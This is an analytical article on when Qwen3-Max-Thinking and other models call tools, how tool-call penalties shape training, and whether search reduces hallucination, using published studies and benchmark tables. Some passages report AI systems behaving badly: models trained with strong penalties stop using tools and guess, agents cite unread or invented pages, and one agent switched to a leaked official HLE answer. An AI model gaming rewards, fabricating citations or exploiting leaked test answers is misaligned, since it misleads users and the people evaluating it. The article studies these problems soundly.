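The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule. The last column gives the extra cost in percentage points, so a call with a cost of 5 has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 points.

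| Question | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 99% | 98% | −1 | 5 |
| What is Alibaba's share price today? | 1% | 90% | 89 | 5 |
| What is 3,482,915,607 × 7,906,134,258? | 60% | 99% | 39 | −2 |

The model should answer the first question directly. A search would take time and could lead to a wrong answer, for example if the model misread a page about Sydney. It should search for the share price, because its parameters cannot contain today's figure.

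The third question has a 20-digit answer, and the model should use Python. Without it, a reasoning model would have to write out a long multiplication, which could take more tokens than a one-line program and its result. For a reasoning model, calling a tool therefore sometimes saves tokens as well as improving accuracy.

The right choice also depends on the stakes. If someone is checking the dose of a medicine, a correct answer is worth far more than in a pub quiz, so R is larger and even a small gain in accuracy justifies a search.

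The rule is hard to apply because the model doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate how likely it is to be right. It can err in both directions. Overuse means calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it, which adds cost and slows replies. Underuse means answering without a tool when a call would have been worthwhile. Underuse is harder to notice because it produces an ordinary-looking answer that may be wrong, such as a satay recipe with peanuts for someone whose peanut allergy is stored in memory.

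### How often models call tools needlessly

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure and reduce tool overuse. It defines the overuse rate as α × β, where α is the share of questions a model can answer correctly without tools and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80 out of 100 questions unaided and uses a tool on 40 of those 80, its overuse rate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

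To reduce tool overuse, the researchers built training examples that mix easy and hard steps. A person asked about the newest chip from Tim Cook's company would remember the company but look up the chip, and the researchers wanted a model to do the same. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool, and briefly justified each decision so that the trained model would learn to state why it was or wasn't calling a tool. The examples covered mathematics, facts that change over time, and vague requests where the model should ask the user for details. The researchers then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models on these examples.

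On average, the trained models made 24 percent fewer tool calls and performed 37 percent better than the best baseline. The biggest improvements were on vague requests, where several models learned to ask more questions. The gains were smaller in mathematics, where Mistral-Small's accuracy fell from 76 to 69.75 percent.

The effect on overuse itself was uneven:

| Model and test | Overuse before training | Overuse after training |
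|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school word problems | 66.2% | 37.8% |
| Mistral-7B, school word problems | 30.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B, competition mathematics | 12.5% | 7.8% |

Qian and colleagues also found underuse, especially in large models. The vague requests were each missing two to four details, but GPT-4o asked an average of only 1.17 questions.

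More recent models still make both mistakes. Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models a Python tool and tested them on school word problems that each model usually solved without it. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem, Qwen3-32B 0.37 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.86. Most models were less accurate with the tool, with accuracy falling from 99.2 to 97.6 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 98.0 to 86.5 percent for Gemini. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems, because a model that solved a problem partly by luck would probably do worse on a second test, with or without a tool.

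The researchers also had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate more precisely what it could do unaided. With tools available, it averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved unaided more than 90 percent of the time, but often made no calls on those it had solved less than 20 percent of the time. A model like this therefore calls tools on the wrong questions, rather than simply too often or too rarely.

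In longer tasks, most of the wasted calls can come from questions that do need tools. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require several steps. The models could search, open pages, run Python and read files, much like Qwen3-Max-Thinking. According to a judge model, 82.8 percent of the attempts contained at least one call that the model could have skipped or merged with another, and 68 percent of all calls were removable. Many of the removable calls were aimless searches or checks of facts the model had already confirmed.

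This is the closest published evidence for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, since the models tested come from the same company and a nearby generation. But they are far smaller, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the results depend on how the judge model classified which calls mattered.

### Python for 12 to the power of 3

Alibaba has not published how often Qwen3-Max-Thinking calls tools needlessly, but one of the company's samples seems to show it doing so. A developer asks for 12 to the power of 3 with search, the extractor and the interpreter enabled. The model runs Python once and answers 1,728.

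A reasoning model can almost certainly work this out without a tool, since 12 × 12 = 144 and 144 × 12 = 1,728. The model includes these steps in its answer, although it had already received the result by then. By the rule above, the call added almost nothing and made the model process its context a second time.

A single sample is weak evidence of the model's general behavior, particularly since Alibaba chose it to demonstrate the interpreter. The model did not use either search tool in this sample, so it was somewhat selective. A fairer test would be to give it hundreds of calculations of increasing difficulty and record when it starts using Python. If it ran Python as often for 12 × 12 as for the product of two ten-digit numbers, that would show that it calls tools automatically but hardly adapts to the task.

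### Penalties for tool calls

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model overuse tools. Without a penalty for calls, λ is zero in the rule above, so even a tiny gain justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and the average number of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

The obvious remedy is to lower the reward with each tool call. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.1 per call, and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer then earns 0.9 with one call and 0.7 with three.

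This example uses two questions with invented probabilities. On the easy one, the model is right 98 percent of the time without searching and 99 percent with one search. On the hard one, it is right 20 percent of the time by guessing and 90 percent with two searches. The table gives the average reward for each approach.

| | No search | Search, no penalty | Search, penalty 0.1 | Search, penalty 0.4 |
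|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, one search | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Hard question, two searches | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

With no penalty, searching gives a higher reward on both questions, so the model learns to search even when it hardly helps. With a penalty of 0.1, the model learns the desired behavior of answering the easy question directly and searching for the hard one. With a penalty of 0.4, the two searches for the hard question lower the reward to 0.18, slightly less than the 0.20 for guessing, so the model learns to guess even though it will be wrong four times out of five. In this example, the switch to guessing happens at a penalty of about 0.39.

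Even a small penalty on tool calls can have a large effect. If every attempt at a question is correct, the attempts' scores differ only because of the number of calls. The usual advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which makes that difference count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers on other questions.

In their own experiment, Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. The average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy barely changed, but the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 40.0 to 35.8 percent.

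Penalties can also fail completely. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OTC-PO, an existing method that compares each attempt with the shortest correct attempt in its group. As the attempts get shorter, the standard for the next round gets shorter too. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. *AdaTIR* (2026) also reports a loss of accuracy with this kind of penalty.

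Researchers have tried several ways to discourage only the needless calls:

- Relax the penalty on hard questions. In Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them without tools. If 14 of the 16 are correct, one extra call costs a correct attempt about 55 percent of its reward. If only two are correct, it costs about 8 percent.
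- Judge each call. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a second model label each call as necessary or unnecessary, and penalises only the unnecessary ones. The judge asks whether a competent model would need the tool, which may not match what the model in training knows.
- Set a budget in advance. Ye and colleagues estimate how many calls each task needs before training starts, so the standard cannot tighten. They also give wrong answers partial credit for the evidence gathered, which makes guessing without any research less attractive.
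- Allow some calls for free. Yuan and colleagues give a separate bonus for low tool costs, on top of the reward for a correct answer. The model keeps the whole bonus until its costs reach a target, after which the bonus shrinks steadily to zero at twice the target.

Chen and colleagues' method improved the average score of Qwen2.5-7B by about 7 percent compared with ordinary GRPO and reduced tool calls by 18 percent. They note that the standard benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model has stopped using tools on easy problems, because they contain mostly hard ones.

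The budget method raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on GAIA from 51.3 to 57.4 percent and cut its calls from 10.7 to 5.2 per task. Much of the reduction, at least in the 9-billion version, came from attempts that had previously run to the 20-call limit. But on a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, the 9-billion version's score fell from 75.8 to 63.2 percent at the setting that cut calls more. Few of the calls on these questions were unnecessary, so the model had begun to skip necessary ones.

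Alibaba has not said whether it penalised tool calls when it trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It says the training used rule-based and model-based feedback, either of which could include a penalty. Running Python to calculate 12 to the power of 3 is what one would expect from a model trained with a weak penalty or none, but a model trained with a stronger penalty could also do it.

### Automatic or manual selection

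The main argument for letting the model choose is that users often can't, because the need for a tool may become clear only partway through a task. Alibaba Cloud presents automatic selection mostly as a convenience. The mortgage example requires a search for the interest rate and then Python to calculate the payment, so a user who had to pick one tool before asking would have only half of what the task requires. They could turn on both tools in advance, but the model would still have to decide when to use them.

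Manual control makes costs easier to predict. With search enabled, the same question might lead to no searches or to five, and each search cost a cent outside mainland China in January. A company answering a million questions a month would have to estimate its bill from past usage, and the bill could change whenever Alibaba updated the model.

Privacy is another reason for users to control whether the model can search. When the model searches, words from a confidential conversation may end up in a query. Alibaba says it masks sensitive details, but a lawyer asking about an unannounced merger may not want any query sent at all. Turning search off prevents this even when the model would have chosen to search.

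Manual control also makes answers easier to reproduce. A researcher who repeats a question a month later may get a different answer because the model did not search the second time, or because the web pages have changed. Turning tools off removes both of these causes, though answers can still vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

Asking the model to use fewer tools is a poor substitute for these controls. When Sun and colleagues told models to use tools "only if necessary", the models behaved almost exactly as before. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, but it also removed useful ones. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task.

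Ye and colleagues propose a compromise: users choose low or high effort, and the model decides on individual calls. They trained the model with a different penalty for each setting, so it learned what the labels mean. On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter version averaged 3.4 calls and 39.8 percent correct at low effort, and 4.4 calls and 43.8 percent at high effort. Adding the low-effort label to the prompt of the model without this training reduced calls far less and lowered accuracy more.

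Alibaba doesn't describe a setting like this for Qwen3-Max-Thinking's tools, but developers can get some of the same control by enabling different tools for different requests. A bank, for instance, could let its assistant use search for questions about current interest rates but turn search off whenever a customer mentions an account. The model would still decide whether to search, but only when the bank had made search available.

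## Whether the tools reduce hallucination

In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud credits two of the three tools with reducing hallucination: "Empirically, we observe that the Search and Memory tools effectively mitigate hallucinations." The Alizila article repeats the claim almost word for word. "Empirically" implies that the Qwen team saw a difference in some kind of trial, but neither text gives a figure, a test set or a comparison with the tools turned off.

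Neither text makes this claim for the code interpreter, which they describe only as a way to run code and solve complex problems. Alibaba doesn't explain the omission, but some researchers treat wrong calculations as a separate kind of error. For example, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning, not hallucination.

### How each tool can help or mislead

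Search can replace recall with a source, memory can replace a guess about the user with a stored fact, and the code interpreter can replace mental arithmetic with a computed result.

Each tool can also introduce errors. A web page may be wrong, a stored memory may be out of date, and the model may misdescribe a program's output, as when it counted 43 digits in a 44-digit number. When it uses search, the model may also cite a page that doesn't support its answer.

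A model with tools can also appear to have checked a claim when it hasn't. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. In August 2026 they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model might have made the same mistake without searching, since its training data ended in February, but the citation made the mistake more convincing.

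### How to count hallucinations

A model that can't answer a question correctly can give a wrong answer or decline to answer. Only the wrong answer is a hallucination, so a test has to count the two separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and define three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
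- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly. It can rise even when the model gives fewer wrong answers. Here is an invented example with 100 questions and no partly correct answers:

| | Tools off | Tools on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 |
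| Wrong | 30 | 21 |
| Declined | 30 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/60 = 50% | 21/30 = 70% |
| Omniscience Index | 10 | 49 |

With tools on, the user gets 30 more correct answers and nine fewer wrong ones. The hallucination rate still rises, because the model now attempts most of the questions it used to decline. It fails to answer fewer questions correctly, but a larger share of those failures are wrong answers instead of refusals. Alibaba could accurately describe such a result as a 30 percent cut in false answers, and a critic could accurately call it a 20-point rise in the hallucination rate. The phrase "mitigate hallucinations" therefore means little without a stated measure.

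A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining more questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 percent. It must have declined, or partly answered, nearly every question it could not get right.

### The model's score with tools off

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has tested Qwen3-Max-Thinking for hallucination, but without tools. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues selected them to be hard for leading models. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

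The table shows results from March 2026. The two middle columns follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis published.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 29.9% | 64.3% | 5.8% | 91.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 20.5% | 53.3% | 26.2% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.3% | 42.4% | 23.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.7% | 32.5% | 21.8% | 59.8% |
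| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 90.9% |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking gave more than twice as many wrong answers as correct ones and rarely declined to answer. Its index was −34, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). MiniMax-M2.1 gave fewer correct answers but had a slightly better index because it declined more often. Gemini 3 Pro had nearly the same hallucination rate as Qwen3-Max-Thinking, although it gave far fewer wrong answers.

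These questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so the model will be wrong less than 64 percent of the time in ordinary use. The test was run with tools off, so it can't confirm or refute Alibaba's claim. It does show that the model makes many errors that search could correct. But a model that seldom declines to answer when it lacks the answer may also fail to search when it should.

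Later models do better on the same test. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports an index of 14 and a hallucination rate of 23 percent for Qwen3.7-Max, which achieved that rate partly by declining to answer more than half the questions. A Qwen model can therefore hallucinate much less without any tools, though it answers fewer questions. By September 2026 the highest index was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

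### The same models with and without search

The best evidence on search comes from experiments that ask a model the same questions with search off and then on. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested models this way on 783 factual questions about events that happened before their training ended. The results below come from tests in August 2026. With search on, each model could choose to search up to twice per question.

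| Model | Correct, search off | Correct, search on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |

Search also made some correct answers wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 questions. Compared with its answers without search, 295 went from wrong to right, 33 went from right to wrong, and 143 stayed wrong. Kale gives similar counts for the two larger models, but those counts include more initially wrong answers than the models' reported accuracy allows, so Haiku's are more reliable.

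Search made the models right more often, but they also became overconfident, so their stated confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Kale asked the models how confident they were in each answer and measured the average gap between that confidence and their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

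The models did worse on 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, such as who currently runs a company. With search on, they answered 61 to 71 percent correctly. Some errors came from not searching, which happened on 6 to 12.5 percent of these questions. When the models searched and still got the answer wrong, the usual cause was a badly worded query or a poor source. A simple program that always gave them a summary of the top two Google results raised the scores to between 85 and 91 percent.

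Kale counted only correct answers, so the study doesn't show how often the models declined to answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They tested nine models, including Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions have no proper answer because they concern the future, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The right response to these is to decline, point out the problem or ask for clarification.

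With a tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 62.2 to 72.8 percent. On the unanswerable ones, its share of appropriate responses fell from 53.3 to 51.2 percent. The whole decline came from ambiguous questions, where the share fell from 31.9 to 23.7 percent. Presumably the model found a page about one of the two Georgias and stopped asking which one the user meant. The average share across the nine models fell more, from 54.7 to 47.7 percent, and that of the small model Hermes3-3B fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent.

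*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also tested how well five Qwen3 models find and correct hallucinations in existing text. Web search made them express uncertainty less often and improved their performance, though stronger models gained only a little.

### Long answers with citations

Short factual questions are the easiest case for search, because one page often contains the whole answer. *HalluHard* tests longer answers about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, and the model is instructed to cite sources. In the first three areas, a judge model looks up individual claims and checks whether the cited source exists and supports them. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. For programming, the hallucination rate is the share of responses, not claims, that contain an invented package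 or function, or a similar error.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), search off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), search on | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

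Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2. But with search on, GPT-5.2 hallucinated slightly more on legal questions, as did Claude on programming questions. Chance could explain these small increases, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

In the research questions, search prevented invented sources better than it prevented invented content. The share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, while the share that the source did not support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to the models' inability to open PDFs from search results, since many research papers are PDFs. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 87.9 percent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

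The rates are far lower on easier material. OpenAI measured false claims in long factual answers from GPT-5 in thinking mode. On three tests, 1.1, 1.4 and 3.7 percent of claims were false with browsing off, compared with 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 percent with browsing on. OpenAI also found that 4.5 percent of the same model's claims were incorrect on real ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, so the error rate in ordinary use can be several times higher than on benchmarks.

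### Errors in citations

A citation helps only if the page exists, the model has read enough of it, and it supports the answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the pages cited by ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exist. Between 5 and 18 percent of the web addresses they cited did not open. Between 3 and 13 percent had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may have been real.

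More searching did not always produce better citations. Google's deep research agent, which writes long reports after many searches, apparently invented 13.3 percent of the web addresses it cited, compared with 4.8 percent for the same Gemini model with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not confirm this from outside the system. They also built a tool that lets a model check its links. With the tool, the share of GPT-5.1's links that did not open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent.

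A working link can still lead to a page that contradicts the answer. Walters and colleagues tested for this with 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. Search raised accuracy on true-or-false claims by 27 to 42 percentage points for every model they tested. But the models often answered from the excerpts in the search results without opening a page. These answers were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model opened a page and cited it.

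Part of this gap might exist because the models opened pages for different questions, so the researchers also put the right page into the context. Of 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, accepted 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself and none when it was given the page. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors to 8 on 49 claims. The researchers then examined Qwen3-8B's internal computations on questions about footballers' clubs. In failed cases, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the last layers. Reading the right page therefore doesn't always override what a model learned in training.

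Qwen3-8B was also the weakest of the seven tested configurations on citations. It opened no page in 76 percent of its searches, and in 9.4 percent of its answers it cited a page that contradicted what it said. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a far larger model and may read more carefully. But it cannot open pages under `agent`, Alibaba's default search strategy for developers, so every answer depends on what the search tool returns. Developers who care about current facts have good reason to choose `agent_max`.

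Search can also seem to confirm something that does not exist. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examined recommendations for "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Even with search enabled, about half of the distinct skill names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended were invented, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. A search can find a phrase in use online even when no add-on has that name.

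### How far the evidence supports Alibaba

Alibaba's claim that search reduces hallucination is probably true on average. Search improved accuracy or reduced false claims in models from several companies, including an earlier Qwen reasoning model, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking makes enough errors without tools to leave plenty of room for improvement. The size of the effect is unknown. In other models, search removed from a small share to more than two-thirds of the errors, and it made results worse on a few kinds of question. Alibaba's launch table compares scores on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools, but the scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the model hallucinated or declined to answer the rest.

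The claim that memory reduces hallucination has much weaker support, because none of these experiments tested it. Stored facts should reduce wrong guesses about the user, but they can't help the model answer questions such as who runs PayPal.

A direct test would ask one snapshot of the model the same questions in thinking mode with search off, with search available, and with search results supplied every time. Comparing the first two conditions would show what adaptive search adds, and comparing the last two would show how many errors come from the model's failure to search. The questions should cover stable facts and recently changed facts, some should have no answer, and the instructions should allow the model to decline. The testers would report correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers separately, and check whether each cited page supports the answer.

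Outsiders could run this part through Alibaba's API while it still serves the snapshot. Memory would need a separate comparison in Qwen Chat, with invented users and some deliberately outdated memories. Alibaba is best placed to run that comparison because it can switch the tool on and off while keeping everything else the same.

The test would need a fairly large set of questions. If search corrects b answers and spoils d out of n, the gain in accuracy is (b − d)/n, with a standard error of about

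√(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n.

If the tools correct 150 wrong answers in a set of 1,000 questions and make 50 right answers wrong, the gain is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4, so the true gain probably lies between 7 and 13 points. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the true gain could be from about 1 to 19 points.

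## What the benchmark scores show about tool use

Alibaba's launch table gives scores both with and without tools for only one test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 30.2 percent without tools and 49.8 percent with them, the highest with-tools score of the five models in the table. The model leads on only three of the other 18 tests, and on none of the four that Alibaba groups under "Tool Use".

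### HLE with and without tools

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes an exam of multiple-choice and short-answer questions in dozens of subjects. Each question should have a single answer that is easy to verify but hard to find with a quick web search. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer.

The final version of the exam has 2,500 public questions, about 41 percent of them in mathematics, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The organisers also keep a private set. VentureBeat gave the total as 3,000, the exam's size when it first appeared in January 2025.

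Tools help with some of these questions more than others. A question about the anatomy of a particular bird may become easy once a model finds the right journal article, and Python can carry out a long calculation. Search and Python may be of little help with a mathematics question that requires an original idea.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of questions missed without tools |
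|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2% | 49.8% | 19.6 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 43.2% | 12.4 | 18% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 35.5% | 45.5% | 10.0 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% |

The last column adjusts for the fact that low-scoring models have more room to improve, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking still comes first. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 is the most informative, because the two models start within a point of each other and Qwen3-Max-Thinking gains 7.2 points more.

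Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 4.0-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro with tools is unlikely to be due to chance, because a score near 50 percent on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about one point.

### Why the gain does not measure tool choice

The HLE score measures only whether final answers are correct. A model that searched on every question would get the same score as one that searched only when necessary, if both gave the same answers. Like other hard benchmarks, HLE also offers little opportunity to test whether a model avoids using tools when it doesn't need them.

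Alibaba's table has no score for a third run with a search on every question, which would help show the effect of the model's choices about when to search, as it would for hallucination. If that run also reached 49.8 percent, the choices would have saved money without affecting accuracy. If it reached only 45 percent, they would have raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

The test conditions are also unclear. The table in Alibaba Cloud's copy of the launch post has six footnote markers, two of them on the HLE rows, but the copy omits the notes themselves. It leaves several questions open:

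- Which tools the models had. The Alizila article describes the result as "with search tools", so search was on, but Python may or may not have been available too.
- Which questions the scores cover. Some HLE questions include images, which Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't read, so Alibaba may have used only the text questions.
- Whether Alibaba blocked websites that host the answers.
- Whether Alibaba tested the other four models itself or took the scores from their developers.

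The last of these could change the ranking, because a model with a weaker search engine or a lower limit on tool calls would gain less from its tools, even if it chose among them well.

Qwen published notes of this kind for Qwen3.5, the model that followed in February. According to these notes, most of its search agents condensed earlier material with a simple method so that a long search would fit into the context. Alibaba may have used different settings for Qwen3-Max-Thinking in January.

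*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several newer models on HLE with the same search set-up, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Tools added 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. These gains are much smaller than Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, but four attempts also raise the score without tools, which leaves less for the tools to add.

The same researchers questioned whether high scores show skill at searching. They took BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, and removed every document that supported the right answer, so the models' searches found only irrelevant or misleading pages. On average, the models solved 6.2 percent of the questions, compared with 26.1 percent when they had no search tool and answered from their parameters. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 percent without the tool to 8.0 percent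 with it.

The search records suggest this is because the models did much of their searching to confirm guesses. More than half of their queries started from an idea in their own reasoning, not from something they had found. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. A model that knows more will make better guesses, so its score with tools partly reflects what it knew before it searched.

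To reduce this effect, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With tools, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on the original BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. HLE has no comparable safeguard, since most of its questions concern established knowledge.

HLE also rarely calls for the kind of combined tool use that Alibaba advertises. In QbitAI's launch-day report, *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), a journalist asked which shares rising memory-chip prices had affected and requested a chart. The model searched for information, then ran Python to analyse it and draw the chart. This illustrates tool choice better than most exam questions do, but a single demonstration can't show how often the model chooses the right tools.

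### Heavy mode: 49.8 or 58.3

Press reports give two HLE scores with tools. The higher one, 58.3 percent, comes from heavy mode, which uses extra computation on each question.

The standard way to use extra computation is parallel sampling. The model attempts a question several times independently, and software combines the results, for instance by taking the most common answer. Many of the attempts repeat the same reasoning. In heavy mode, the model makes fewer attempts at a time but works in several rounds. After each round, a step that Alibaba calls "take-experience" extracts the main lessons, and the next round starts with them.

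For example, first-round attempts at a chemistry question might all give the same formula for a reaction's product but split between two structures. The lessons would record that the formula is settled and the structure is not, so the second round can focus on the structure.

Passing on lessons also takes far less space than passing on full attempts. Ten attempts of 30,000 tokens each would take up 300,000 tokens, more than the model's context can hold, while ten summaries of 1,000 tokens each would take up only 10,000.

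Alibaba compared heavy mode with parallel sampling at roughly the same token use. The table adds the model's ordinary scores from the launch post:

| Test | Ordinary | Parallel sampling | Heavy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| HLE without tools | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
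| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 |

Heavy mode scored 58.3, compared with 49.8 in ordinary use. If the test conditions were otherwise the same, parallel sampling accounts for 6.0 points of that 8.5-point gain, and passing lessons between rounds accounts for the other 2.5. The 2.5-point gain is small but probably real, because heavy mode beat parallel sampling by at least 2.0 points on all five tests. Tools add about as much in heavy mode (21.8 points) as in ordinary use (19.6).

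The launch post doesn't give the number of attempts, rounds or tokens, so the amount of compute needed for the extra points is unknown. It also doesn't explain where users can turn on heavy mode. The 49.8 percent score is therefore the better guide to what a user would get.

VentureBeat compared Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of 49.8 percent with the other models' ordinary scores, including 45.5 percent for GPT-5.2-Thinking and 45.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. QbitAI used the same scores for the other models but Qwen's 58.3 percent, which it reached with extra computation. This makes the lead over Gemini look like 12.5 points instead of 4.0. Other models also improve with extra computation. For example, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites HLE scores of 38.6 percent for Grok 4 with web access and 44.4 percent for its Heavy version.

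### Finding the exam's answers online

HLE's questions and answers are public, so a model with web search can come across them during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, one of HLE's two organisers, looked for this in three Perplexity search agents. For about 3.4 percent of HLE questions, or 80 to 86 per agent, the search results included a copy of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and switched to it.

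When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak raised the overall score by about half a point. Even if the agents got every one of those questions right only because of the leak, it would have added no more than 3.4 points.

Blocking one site doesn't remove every leak, because people also discuss exam questions in papers, blogs and forums. Scores also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages from before the exam's release. But agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that those companies' tools can't read the site's dataset previews. Any benefit Qwen3-Max-Thinking gets from leaks would likewise depend on Alibaba's search engine and web extractor.

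Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, tested Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's smaller research agent, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. It scored 15.4 percent without web search and 24.8 percent with it. On three of the questions, it opened a page containing both the question and the answer, and it answered all three correctly.

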